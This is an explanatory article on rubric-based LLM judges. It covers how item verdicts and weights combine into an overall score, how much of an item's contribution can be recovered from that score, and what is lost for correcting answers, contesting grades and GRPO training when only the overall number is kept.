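# Recovering item contributions from the overall score of a rubric-based LLM judge

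## Rubrics, judges and the meaning of a contribution

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for grading a piece of work. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays and exams. Developers of large language models now use them to grade what the models write, usually with another language model, an "LLM judge", as the grader. The judge compares an answer with the rubric and, in many setups, returns a single overall score. Someone who sees that score may want to know which lines of the rubric produced it. Whether they can find out depends on what else the judge recorded and on what they mean by "produced".

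Each line of a rubric is an item, which states one thing to check or rate. Papers also call an item a criterion, check, factor or attribute. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require a rubric to put its criteria in words, organise them, divide them into mutually independent units, and allow a grader to verify each one separately. The judge's decision on one item is the item verdict. It can be a yes or no, a level on an ordered scale, or a choice among unordered categories. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, supports all three. An item usually also has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts.

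In an invented example, a parent asks a chatbot how to treat a small child's fever, and a judge grades the reply on five yes/no items.

| Weight | Item | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Lists the warning signs that call for emergency care | yes |
| 4 | Gives the correct dose for the child's weight | no |
| 3 | Warns against combining two products with the same active ingredient | yes |
| 2 | Explains how to take the child's temperature | no |
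| 1 | Uses plain language | yes |

The reply earns 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 of the 15 available points, so its overall score is 9/15 = 0.60.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that weights determine which of two answers ranks higher, and therefore which answers developers select as training data or reward. Equal weights are the simplest choice, but with them an item about formatting counts as much as one essential to the request, and a property that two items describe counts twice.

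Rubrics are most useful where a task has no answer key. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can use "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", in which the program marks the model's answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. No such program exists for medical advice. One alternative is a reward model, a network that learns from pairs of answers which of the two people prefer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that these networks need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. They propose instead that a judge grade each training answer against a rubric specific to its prompt, with the score as the reward. A verifiable reward is then the special case of a rubric with a single item of weight 1.

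The same reasoning applies to evaluation. HealthBench, which Gunjal and colleagues use to test their medical models, pairs 5,000 clinical conversations with about 48,000 clinician-written criteria. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) argues more generally that reward models and judges without a rubric collapse several dimensions of quality into one opaque number, and that a rubric adds an interpretable intermediate step. That step helps a later reader only if the judge writes it down, which not all judges do.

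### From items to one number

Gunjal and colleagues describe two ways to turn a rubric into a score. In explicit aggregation the judge decides the items one by one and a fixed formula combines the verdicts:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the answer, $k$ the number of items and $w_j$ the weight of item $j$. The verdict $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies the item and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weights. This formula gives the 0.60 for the fever reply.

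Variants are common. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of AI research agents, uses the same ratio with weights from human annotators. *BLUEX v2* (2026), which grades open answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, weights all items equally, so the score is the fraction of items met. Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights for faults. If the rubric has any positive weights, their formula subtracts the penalties from the points earned, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

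In implicit aggregation the judge reads the whole rubric and does the combining itself:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,\hat{y}) = f_{\phi}\left(x,\hat{y},\{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\right)$$

The function $f_{\phi}$ is the language model, and $d_j$ is the text of item $j$ together with a label for its importance. The expression is not a sum, so it has no term that belongs to a single item. *Rubrics as Rewards* prompts the judge to consider all the items "holistically" and return an object with one field, a rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest training results this way, so developers have a reason to choose this method even though it records less than the others.

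Even with explicit aggregation, the weights printed in a rubric may not be the weights used in the score. One sample rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* concerns the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a patient with severe acidosis. Its items have weights from 5 down to 2, plus a "pitfall" item (a common mistake or omission) at −1. For explicit aggregation, however, the researchers set weights by category, with 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. This moves the pitfall item from the smallest weight in the rubric, ignoring the sign, to nearly the largest, so contributions calculated from the printed weights would be wrong.

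### What the judge reports

Explicit and implicit aggregation describe how the score is produced. Judges also differ in what they output, and four arrangements are in use.

The most thorough method sends the judge a single item per call. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, each call contains the conversation and one item, and the judge returns an explanation and a true/false field. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applies the method to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions, with a separate GPT-4.1 request for each of the 41,180 items in their rubrics. The method records a verdict for every item, and the judge reaches each verdict without the other items in its prompt.

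Some HealthBench items describe faults, such as an overly verbose response, so a verdict of "true" on those items counts against the answer. A missing verdict is also different from a "no". When the judge's reply is unreadable, *JHealthBench-L* retries up to ten times and then leaves the case out of the model's score instead of counting the item as unmet.

Giving the judge the whole rubric at once and asking for a verdict on every item takes fewer requests. The judge in *BLUEX v2* works this way and adds a brief justification to each verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran the same judges with separate calls and with a single call on 5,003 answer-item pairs. They call the single-call version "holistic", which can be confusing because Chen and colleagues use the term for a rubric that yields only one overall judgment. The scoring formula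 works the same way on verdicts from a single call as on verdicts from separate calls. But because the judge produces all the verdicts in one reading, a general impression of the answer may carry over from one item to the next (the halo effect).

Other judges return item scores and an overall score in the same pass. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had judges compare two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then reflect on how much each should count in the domain, and then give a final verdict on a five-point scale. *PublicAgent* (2025), a framework for analysing open data, has its judge name a winner on each of four items and then an overall winner. These records contain item judgments and an overall judgment, but no stated rule connects them. The judge may have relied on something that no item mentions, or disregarded an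 item that it had just scored. Feuer and colleagues found that conciseness was disregarded in this way, with a score of its own but no part in the overall verdict.

Finally, the judge may return only an overall score, as in the implicit method of Gunjal and colleagues. This can happen even when the rubric has numeric weights. The rubric in *Taming Variability* (2025) gives 0.60 to correctness, 0.20 to faithfulness, 0.15 to completeness and 0.05 to clarity, but the judge outputs a single number between 0 and 100, with no separate correctness score to multiply by 0.60. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also uses implicit aggregation, with ratings from 1 to 5, but gets a more precise result by using the probabilities that each judge gave to the leading candidate ratings. These probabilities yield a fractional average rating and a measure of the judge's confidence, but no information about any individual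 item.

For the fever reply, the four arrangements would leave these records behind:

| How the judge reports | What the record holds | Can a reader recompute the overall score? |
|---|---|---|
| One call per item | Five verdicts from five separate readings | Yes, given the weights |
| One call, a verdict per item | Five verdicts from one reading | Yes, given the weights |
| Item scores and an overall score | Five verdicts and the judge's own overall score | A formula gives a score, but the judge's own may differ from it |
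| Overall score only | One number | No |

### Three answers to one question

Even a complete record does not settle how much an item contributed, because the word has several meanings. Suppose a judge has graded several hundred answers about medication on two items: "gives the correct dose", with weight 4, and "names a source", with weight 1. For each answer it has returned both verdicts and an overall score of its own from 0 to 100. How much does naming a source contribute? Three analysts could start from this judge and these answers and come back with 20 points, 40 points and 2 points. (The numbers are made up, but nothing about them is far-fetched.)

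The analyst who reports 20 has applied the scoring formula. The source item holds 1 of the 5 units of weight, so on a 100-point scale an answer that satisfies it gains 20 points. This is the item's arithmetic share, which for item $j$ is

$$\frac{w_j c_j}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

It is exact and applies to a single answer, but it describes only the score that the formula produces. The judge's own overall score need not follow the formula.

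The 40 comes from a regression, which finds the weights on the two verdicts that best predict the judge's overall scores across all the answers. Among answers with the same verdict on the dose, those that name a source score about 40 points higher, and this difference is the fitted weight. It is so large because people who name sources also tend to write fuller and more careful answers, which the judge scores highly. The rubric has no item for care, so the regression attributes those extra points to the source item. Fitted weights are also specific to one judge. *JudgeProfile* (2026) distinguishes how a judge perceives an answer on each attribute from how much priority it gives that attribute, and two judges who agree on every item verdict can still combine the verdicts differently.

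The remaining analyst got the figure of 2 by deleting the source from each answer that had one, changing nothing else, and having the judge grade both versions. The overall score dropped by 2 points on average. This drop is the item's causal influence, which is how much the overall score changes when only the quality that the item names changes.

None of the analysts has made a mistake. A writer who wants a better score from this judge should use the 2, and would be badly misled by relying on the 40. Someone who has to explain how a published formula score was produced needs only the 20. The 40 is good for predicting the judge's scores on more answers of the same sort, but it may stop working once writers learn to add a source to a careless answer.

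Real judges show gaps like these. In *What makes the whole?*, Bhat and Varma tested four models as judges of summaries, dialogues and essays. The judges' item scores predicted their overall scores well, accounting for 75.5% to 93.4% of the variance. But when Bhat and Varma degraded single traits of the texts, they found that a good fit does not imply that the overall score is sensitive to the trait.

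An item's arithmetic share of the score can differ from its causal influence even when a formula computes the total, because the formula takes the judge's verdicts as given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sampled 500 HealthBench conversations with one rubric item each, kept the item fixed and reversed the answer. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs. Some of the failures may come from imperfect reversals, but at that rate, even if an item held a third of the rubric's weight, improving the answer on that item could often leave its verdict, and therefore the score, unchanged.

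An item's nominal weight, the one written in the rubric, can also differ from its effective weight, which is its actual effect on how answers are ranked. An item that every answer satisfies has no effect on the ranking, whatever its nominal weight. Less obviously, the two weights can differ when the judge reports the probability that an item is satisfied instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that the gap between a judge's scores for satisfied and unsatisfied cases can vary from item to item, even if the judge separates the two correctly on every item. At equal nominal weight, an item whose probability goes from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the score by four times as much as one whose probability goes from 0.4 to 0.6.

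The three meanings of contribution also require different inputs. Calculating an arithmetic share requires only the verdicts on one answer and the weights actually applied to them. Estimating a fitted weight requires many answers, each with item scores and an overall score. If the judge returned only overall scores, the item scores must come from another source. Measuring causal influence requires no item verdicts, but stored scores are not enough because the judge must still be available to grade edited answers.

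## What a single overall score can reveal about its items

An arithmetic share can only be calculated from item verdicts. An analyst who has only the overall score might try to work back to the verdicts that produced it. This inverse problem may have one solution or many. With a small rubric, the analyst can find out by listing every pattern of verdicts that adds up to the score.

The fever reply earned 9 of 15 points. If the weights are known and every verdict is a plain yes or no, three patterns give that total:

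| Weight | Item | 5 + 4 | 5 + 3 + 1 | 4 + 3 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Warning signs | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | Correct dose | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | Same active ingredient | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | Taking the temperature | no | no | yes |
| 1 | Plain language | no | yes | no |

The middle column shows the judge's real verdicts, but the other columns fit a score of 0.60 equally well. No row has the same verdict in every column, so the score doesn't determine the verdict on any item and only changes the odds. If all patterns were equally likely before the score was known, each of the three heavier items now has a two-in-three chance of a "yes", and each of the two lighter items has a one-in-three chance.

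Other totals are more informative. The five weights allow 32 patterns of verdicts but only 16 totals, from 0 to 15. The three lowest totals (0, 1 and 2) and the three highest (13, 14 and 15) each come from a single pattern, so they determine every verdict. A total of 12 comes from two patterns (5 + 4 + 3 and 5 + 4 + 2 + 1). Both include the items worth 5 and 4, so only those two verdicts are certain. Every total from 5 to 10 comes from three patterns.

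An overall score reveals less about individual items when they all have equal weights. With ten equally weighted items, a score of 6/10 fits 210 pass/fail patterns, the number of ways to choose six items from ten. The reader can tell how many items the answer passed, but not which ones.

### Weights that make every total unique

Choosing suitable weights can prevent this ambiguity. Suppose the five items have weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of the lighter ones, so a reader can work out which items passed by starting with the heaviest. If the total is at least 16, the answer passed that item, and the reader subtracts 16. The reader then compares what remains with 8 and continues down the list in the same way. The fever reply would score 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 out of 31 points, and no other combination of passed items gives 21.

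Weights that double from item to item (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) make a strange rubric. The heaviest item holds more than half the weight, so an answer that passes only that item (16/31) beats one that passes the other four (15/31). The weights 13, 12, 11, 9 and 6 also produce 32 different totals, and no single item dominates. A five-item rubric can therefore have unique totals with only moderately uneven weights.

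They soon become expensive as the rubric grows. Dubroff, Fox and Xu (2020), in *A note on the Erdős distinct subset sums problem*, proved that if $n$ different positive whole-number weights give a different total for every pattern, the largest weight is at least

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$$

which is the number of ways to choose half of the $n$ items (rounded down). This comes to 10 for five items and 252 for ten. Real rubrics are nowhere near that. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, had professionals write 10 to 30 items per question with whole-number weights between −10 and 10. Even the shortest of these rubrics has 1,024 patterns and at most 101 possible totals.

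Different patterns of met and unmet items share a total even more often when weights are set by category. With the category weights of Gunjal and colleagues, the seven items of the sodium bicarbonate rubric have 128 such patterns but only 34 totals. An essential item (1.0) is worth as much as an important item (0.7) and an optional one (0.3) together, so an answer gets the same credit for stating the recommended dose as for explaining both why treatment starts with a partial correction and what the base deficit means.

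### Rounding, penalties, clipping and unknown formulas

Well-chosen weights help readers recover item contributions only if they have the exact total and know how the judge's verdicts were converted into a score. In practice, readers often lack one or the other.

Rounding is the simplest obstacle. A score between 0.00 and 1.00 with two decimals has 101 possible values. Six yes/no items have 64 possible answer patterns, so each pattern could have its own score, but seven items have 128, so some patterns must share a score. With a whole-number rating from 1 to 10, this happens at four items, which have 16 patterns for 10 values.

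When items have equal weights, reporting the score to more decimals does not help identify which items an answer met. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives each item in a dimension the same number of points and multiplies them by 1 if the answer meets the item, 0.5 if it partly meets it, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One reply met one of seven items, partly met three and omitted three, for a score of 35.71 out of 100. There are 140 ways to distribute those outcomes among the items. If every item allowed all four outcomes, 1,918 patterns would give 35.71, including some with three fully met items and an error.

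Penalties create this ambiguity even between very different answers. Suppose the fever rubric gains a sixth item, "recommends aspirin", with weight −5, because aspirin can be dangerous for children. A score of 9/15, or 0.60, now fits four patterns. Three are the earlier patterns, in which the reply doesn't recommend aspirin. In the fourth, the reply earns 14 points and loses 5 for recommending it. The same score could therefore belong to an incomplete but harmless reply or to an almost complete one that makes a dangerous recommendation.

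A worked example in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) has the same weakness. Two merits with weights 10 and 5 receive scores of 4 and 2 out of 4, and a fault with weight −10 receives a 3. The answer's score is 100 × (50 − 30)/60 = 33.3. Scores of 2 on both merits and 1 on the fault would also give 33.3. The study's full rubrics have 16 to 77 items per task, and 415 of the 3,934 items are faults.

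Clipping scores to between 0 and 1 can give different patterns the same score, even when the weights give each pattern a unique total. For example, the weights 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and −32, where the last is for a fault, give 64 unique totals. Every answer with the fault has a negative total, though, and Rao and Callison-Burch's formula raises negative totals to 0. All 32 patterns with the fault therefore get the same score as an answer that passes nothing and has no fault. *An Inspectable LLM Council* avoids this problem by keeping negative scores. Clipping at 1 has no effect in Rao and Callison-Burch's formula, because penalties can only lower a score, but it merges patterns if bonus points can take a total past the maximum. Akyürek and colleagues had a related problem when they compared models by category of item. On some tasks every item in a category was a fault, and the usual scoring method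 did not separate the models, so they rescaled the scores between the lowest and highest possible values.

An overall score reveals least about its items when the formula is unknown. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two short answers to a question about getting to campus, scored on four items. The first answer passes two items by naming two travel options and mentioning the cost. The second passes the other two by selecting a single option and staying within 12 words. If the first two items have weight 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, the answers score 0.70 and 0.30. Swapping the weights swaps the scores, and the rubric permits either weighting. A reader who sees 0.70 without knowing the weights cannot tell which two items the answer passed.

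When a rubric doesn't say how to weigh items against each other, judges often pick a winner without stating the assumption behind the choice. GPT-6.1-sol did this in 29.8% of 400 conflicts that Pan and colleagues had verified. They also gave exact item results to six open-weight judges with reasoning switched off, and told them not to choose when each answer was better on something. The judges chose anyway in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. When a choice stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped, it always favoured the answer that won on more items. This suggests a hidden formula with equal weights, but the evidence is 577 choices, about 7% of all the judgments, so it would be risky to assume that a judge just counts the items each answer wins.

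### How much information the score carries

The loss can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely, so five independent verdicts of this kind carry 5 bits. If all 32 patterns are equally likely and $n_t$ of them give the total $t$, the information in the total is

$$H = 5 - \frac{1}{32}\sum_t n_t \log_2 n_t$$

With weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, six totals can each come from only one item pattern, four from two patterns and six from three. Totals with one pattern add nothing to the sum, which is 4 × 2 × 1 + 6 × 3 × 1.585 = 36.53, so $H$ is 5 − 36.53/32, or about 3.86 bits. With weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the total retains all 5 bits, while with five equal weights it retains about 2.20. With ten equally weighted items, it retains about 2.71 of 10 bits.

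A figure of 3.86 out of 5 measures how much the score narrows down the whole pattern of verdicts. It does not mean that a reader can recover about three-quarters of the verdicts, and the 9/15 case shows that a score can narrow down the pattern without settling any item. The figure also overstates the information because it assumes that all patterns are equally likely, when good answers tend to pass most items and bad ones tend to fail most.

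A rating from 1 to 5 can carry at most $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, and a rating from 1 to 10 at most 3.32. A judge reaches these limits only if it uses every rating equally often. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that language models can concentrate on one label, such as the 3 on a five-point scale. If three-quarters of the answers get a 3 and the rest are spread evenly over the other four ratings, the rating carries only 1.31 bits. Some of that information may reflect length or style instead of any item. The fractional ratings in *Judging the Judges* can carry more than 2.32 bits, but the additional information is about the judge's confidence.

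For some purposes the missing verdicts do not matter, and test theory has a precise example. In the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, a person of ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $b_i$ correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\theta - b_i}}{1 + e^{\theta - b_i}}$$

Under this model, the number of correct answers is a sufficient statistic for ability, which means it contains all the test's information about $\theta$. Two people who each get 6 of the same 10 items right receive the same ability estimate, even if they got different items right. This is because $\theta$ cancels out among people with the same total, so the probability of each pattern of answers depends only on the item difficulties.

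But the total still does not show which six items a person got right, and the items' difficulties only give odds. If two items are two units apart in difficulty and a person got exactly one of them right, there is an 88% chance that it was the easier one. Similarly, an overall score could be enough for a developer to rank answers but useless for explaining any one of them. The parallel is limited because Rasch's result applies to unweighted counts of items that all separate strong from weak candidates equally well. Rubric authors usually weight items by importance, and a total weighted that way need not be sufficient.

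### Three recovery problems

So far, the weights have mostly been known and the verdicts missing. An analyst may instead have the verdicts but not the weights, or have neither. All three problems assume that the score is a weighted sum of the verdicts, as in explicit aggregation.

**Recovering the verdicts on one answer** requires the exact score, the weights the formula actually used, and the possible values of a verdict. A computer can then try every pattern of verdicts, which is quick for 20 yes/no items because there are only about a million patterns. But too many patterns usually fit the score to tell which is right. An item's verdict is certain only if it is the same in all the matching patterns. Scores for further answers do not help, because each answer adds its own unknown verdicts.

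**Recovering the weights from known verdicts** is much more promising. Each answer supplies one equation, and the unknown weights are the same in all of them. The analyst needs at least as many answers as items, and the verdicts must vary enough to separate the items' effects. If two items always pass or fail together, the analyst can recover only their combined weight. If an item's verdict never changes, the analyst can't distinguish its effect from a constant added to every score. When the scores are noisy, the analyst can use regression instead of solving the equations exactly.

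Rao and Callison-Burch had to estimate item weights for RiceChem, a set of 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions, because the data contained item verdicts and the teaching assistants' scores but no weights. They used least squares, which minimises the squared errors in the predicted scores. The estimated weights clustered near whole numbers, and for three of the four questions they explained at least 98.5% of the variance in scores. Conditions were good, with about 300 students and only six to eight items per question. The near-whole weights also suggest that the teaching assistants were adding up points, which an analyst cannot assume of a judge that returns its own rating.

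When a rubric limits the weights without fixing them, Pan and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest possible difference between two answers' scores over all permitted weights. They name a winner only if the same answer is ahead at both extremes.

**Recovering both weights and verdicts from overall scores alone** has no unique solution. Suppose a judge gives three answers scores of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Two items weighted 0.3 and 0.7 would produce these scores if the first answer passed only the 0.3 item, the second passed only the 0.7 item, and the third passed both. Three items weighted 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would produce the same scores if the first answer passed one 0.3 item, the second passed one 0.3 item and the 0.4 item, and the third passed all three.

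Engineers face the same problem when they try to separate voices in a recording without knowing how loud each speaker was. Behr and Munk (2015), in *Identifiability for Blind Source Separation of Multiple Finite Alphabet Linear Mixtures*, worked out when a single mixture has a unique solution. For a rubric, their conditions would require a known number of items, verdicts of 0 or 1, positive weights that add up to 1, and a different total for every pattern of verdicts. The answers must also be varied enough. With two items of weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, the possible scores are 0, $a_1$, $a_2$ and 1. If the judge always gives both items the same verdict, only 0 and 1 appear and the weights remain unknown. A single answer that passes just one item reveals both weights, because a score of 0.3 implies weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

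Even then, the analyst does not know which item has which weight. Behr and Munk number their sources from the smallest weight to the largest. That is fine for voices, which an engineer can identify by listening, but with a rubric the analyst wants to know whether the 0.7 belongs to the dose or to the plain language. If two items exchange both their weights and their verdicts, every score stays the same, so the scores are consistent with all 120 ways of matching five items to five weights.

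More data would not remove this obstacle. *On The Determination of Sets By Their Subset Sums* (Ciprietti and Glaudo, 2023) considers what can be recovered from the totals of all possible patterns without knowing which total belongs to which pattern. If the weights are positive whole numbers, one can recover the list of weights, but not which item each belongs to. With penalties, even the list may be ambiguous. A merit worth 3 with faults worth −1 and −2 produces the same eight totals as a fault worth −3 with merits worth 1 and 2. No one could tell from the scores alone which items were merits and which were faults.

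If people or another judge grade the same answers item by item, only the weights are left to estimate.

### Rubrics written for a single prompt

Estimating weights requires many answers graded on the same items, which many current rubrics do not provide. *PRBench* spreads 19,356 items over 1,100 tasks. One item counts it as a fault to discuss a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question, so its weight has no meaning for questions on other subjects. ResearcherBench, a set of questions for AI research agents that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test their framework, has 931 items for 65 questions. An analyst with one scored answer per question would have 65 equations and 931 unknown weights. Each additional question would add one equation and, on average, about 14 unknowns.

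Answers to the same prompt share a rubric, so the analyst could work prompt by prompt, but there may be too few answers to solve for every item. Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models, so one answer from each gives 20 equations per task. The median rubric has 16 items in finance and 17 in law, but a quarter of the law rubrics have 22 or more, which is too many to solve for. In training, Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, more than the average of 7.5 items per rubric. However, 16 attempts by one model at one prompt are likely to pass and fail many of the same items, and the analyst cannot work out the weight of an item on which the attempts never differ.

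Using the same rubric for every prompt would solve this, but Gunjal and colleagues found that models trained with a fixed list of generic items, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than models trained with prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute this to generic items not covering what a particular prompt requires.

A compromise is to pool items by category. Every item in *PRBench* belongs to one of 11 categories, such as legal accuracy or handling uncertainty, and the categories recur across tasks. An analyst who has item verdicts could calculate the share of items each answer passed in each category and estimate how much each category counts towards the overall score. This assumes that items in a category have similar effects, which is doubtful when one may have a weight of 10 and another a weight of 1. It also estimates only the effect of legal accuracy in general, not of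 the particular legal point that an answer got wrong.

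## What is lost when only the overall score is kept

Losing the verdicts on individual rubric items does little harm if people use the score only to rank answers. It matters more when someone has to fix an answer, contest a grade or train a model on the score.

### Repairing an answer

Three patterns of verdicts give the fever reply's score of 0.60, and each needs a different fix. A reply that earned 5 + 3 + 1 points needs the correct dose. One that earned 4 + 3 + 2 has the correct dose but omits the signs that call for emergency care. Giving the chatbot a dosing table could fix the first problem but not the second. A developer who has only the overall score has to grade the reply again item by item to find out which fix it needs.

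Averages over many answers hide the same kind of information. In *CoCA*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with ordinary rubric scores, and its average on the test questions rose from 54.2% to 65.0%. After training, the model passed 36.7% of the items it had failed before, but failed 10.8% of those it had passed. If 54.2% is roughly the share of items passed at the start, the model gained about 17 points and lost about 6. A model that gained 11 points and lost none would have the same average, but no regressions for its developer to look for.

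### Contesting a grade

Suppose a nursing student wrote the fever reply as coursework and believes that the judge missed the dose, which she gave in a footnote. If the judge recorded its verdicts, she can point to the "no" for the dose and show the footnote. A teacher who agrees changes that verdict to "yes", and the formula raises her score from 9/15 to 13/15. If only the overall score of 0.60 was recorded, she has no verdict to contest. She can ask for a regrade, but she couldn't tell from a new score whether the judge had taken the footnote into account.

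*SAGE* (Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts reviews of grant applications and keeps records that people can correct in this way. The paper divides a foundation's rubric into 8 criteria, 37 subcriteria and 228 "aspects", each a concrete check such as whether the costs match the planned activities. For every aspect, the system records a score, the evidence in the application, a rationale and a recommendation. It then combines these records into criterion scores by weighted averaging. A reviewer can confirm or dispute a claim, edit the evidence or change the score without rewriting the rest of the review.

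Varapaev and colleagues tested SAGE on 35 applications from nonprofit organisations. They first compared its scores with the 105 reviews from the original competition, written before SAGE existed. Agreement was modest, with a weighted kappa of 0.29. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more.) SAGE's scores were also higher than the reviewers', by 0.57 points on a five-point scale.

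The foundation's reviewers then reassessed the applications after reading SAGE's drafts. Across 202 criterion scores, the kappa between SAGE and the reviewers was 0.58. A simpler system that graded each criterion with a single prompt reached 0.33 on nearly the same set. This comparison favours SAGE, because the reviewers had seen its drafts and may have moved their scores towards them. The two systems also had different setups and inputs, so the gap can't be attributed to the aspect records alone.

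The study's analysis of individual claims is more relevant to correction. A language model extracted 1,584 claims from SAGE's drafts and matched them with the reviewers' comments. Reviewers confirmed 51.2% of the claims, disputed 18.6% and did not address the other 30.2%. Varapaev and colleagues read through disputed comments and found recurring faults, such as budget evidence used to support a different criterion and conclusions that relied on documents the system had not been given. A reviewer can find such a fault in an aspect record by checking the evidence it cites, but could miss it when given only a plausible overall score. Such records can also show whether a judge repeatedly makes mistakes on the same few items. However, no group of reviewers worked from overall scores alone, so the study does not measure how much the records improved reviewers' corrections.

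### Turning scores into a training signal

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for training language models on scores. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. A judge or a program scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the answer's advantage.
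4. The algorithm makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

For answer $i$ with score $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Some versions, including the one that Zhu and colleagues used, leave out the division. In either version the score is the only thing that the algorithm receives from the judge. Here is what would happen to an invented group of four fever replies:

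| Reply | Points earned | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 3 + 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 4 + 3 + 2 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 5 + 4 + 3 | 0.80 | +1.22 |
| D | 5 + 1 | 0.40 | −1.22 |

Replies A and B have opposite verdicts on four of the five items but the same total, and therefore the same advantage. Because that total equals the group's average, neither reply changes the model. The algorithm neither rewards B for the correct dose nor penalizes it for omitting the warning signs. If the group's average had been lower, the algorithm would have reinforced A and B equally, including their mistakes.

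A model can still learn from such scores. Over many groups, answers that satisfy a heavily weighted item tend to score higher, so training favours that item on average. The models of Gunjal and colleagues improved in this way, even with a judge that returned only a rating. But the signal for any one item is mixed with those for the others, so the model may need many more answers to learn from it.

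### How much a single verdict dilutes one item

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, estimate the size of this loss for a judge that compares two answers. They assume that the answers differ in quality on item $m$ by some amount $\Delta_m$, which nobody observes directly. A judge that considers only this item prefers the first answer with probability

$$p_{\text{item}} = \sigma(\beta \Delta_m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

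where $\beta$ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality. A judge that considers the whole rubric gives item $m$ a share $\alpha_m$ of its attention, and the shares of all the items add up to 1. Its probability of preferring the first answer is

$$p_{\text{whole}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m)\big)$$

where $Z_m$ is the combined effect of the other items. For example, take five equally weighted items with $\beta = 1$ and $\Delta_m = 1$. The single-item judge prefers the better answer 73% of the time. If the answers are equally good on everything else, the whole-rubric judge prefers it only 55% of the time. If the other items favour the second answer slightly, with $Z_m = -0.4$, the figure falls to 45% and the preference reverses.

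To compare the two judges, Motwani and colleagues use Fisher information, which measures how precisely one could estimate $\Delta_m$ from the outcome of a comparison. Changing $\Delta_m$ by a small amount moves the whole-rubric judge's probability by a factor of $\alpha_m$ less, and the information depends on the square of that movement. The ratio is

$$\frac{I_{\text{whole}}}{I_{\text{item}}} = \alpha_m^2 \, \frac{p_{\text{whole}}(1-p_{\text{whole}})}{p_{\text{item}}(1-p_{\text{item}})}$$

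When neither judge is close to certain, the fraction on the right is close to 1. With $K$ equally weighted items, $\alpha_m$ is $1/K$, so a whole-rubric comparison gives about $1/K^2$ as much information about one item as a comparison on that item alone. With five items, an analyst would need about 25 whole-rubric comparisons to learn as much about the dose as from one comparison on the dose alone.

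The calculation favors the whole-rubric judge by treating $Z_m$ as known. In practice, the algorithm receives only which answer won. If an answer with a better dose and clearer language wins, we cannot determine from the result how much each contributed.

Other assumptions make the loss look larger. Judging each item separately takes $K$ comparisons for each pair of answers. With the same number of comparisons, the whole-rubric judge would have about $1/K$ as much information about each item, not $1/K^2$. The formula also uses the same sensitivity $\beta$ for both judges, although a judge that weighs many items may make errors that partly cancel out. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes such averaging for independent errors in item scores. If it made the whole-rubric judge $\sqrt{K}$ times as sensitive, each of its comparisons would also give about $1/K$ as much information about an item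 as judging that item separately. The argument also assumes that a judge asked about one item ignores the rest of the answer, but a halo effect would violate this assumption.

Motwani and colleagues built a training method on this idea. A 4-billion-parameter model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one item at a time. An answer's reward on an item is the share of comparisons it wins. Training starts with one item and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest item has half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest.

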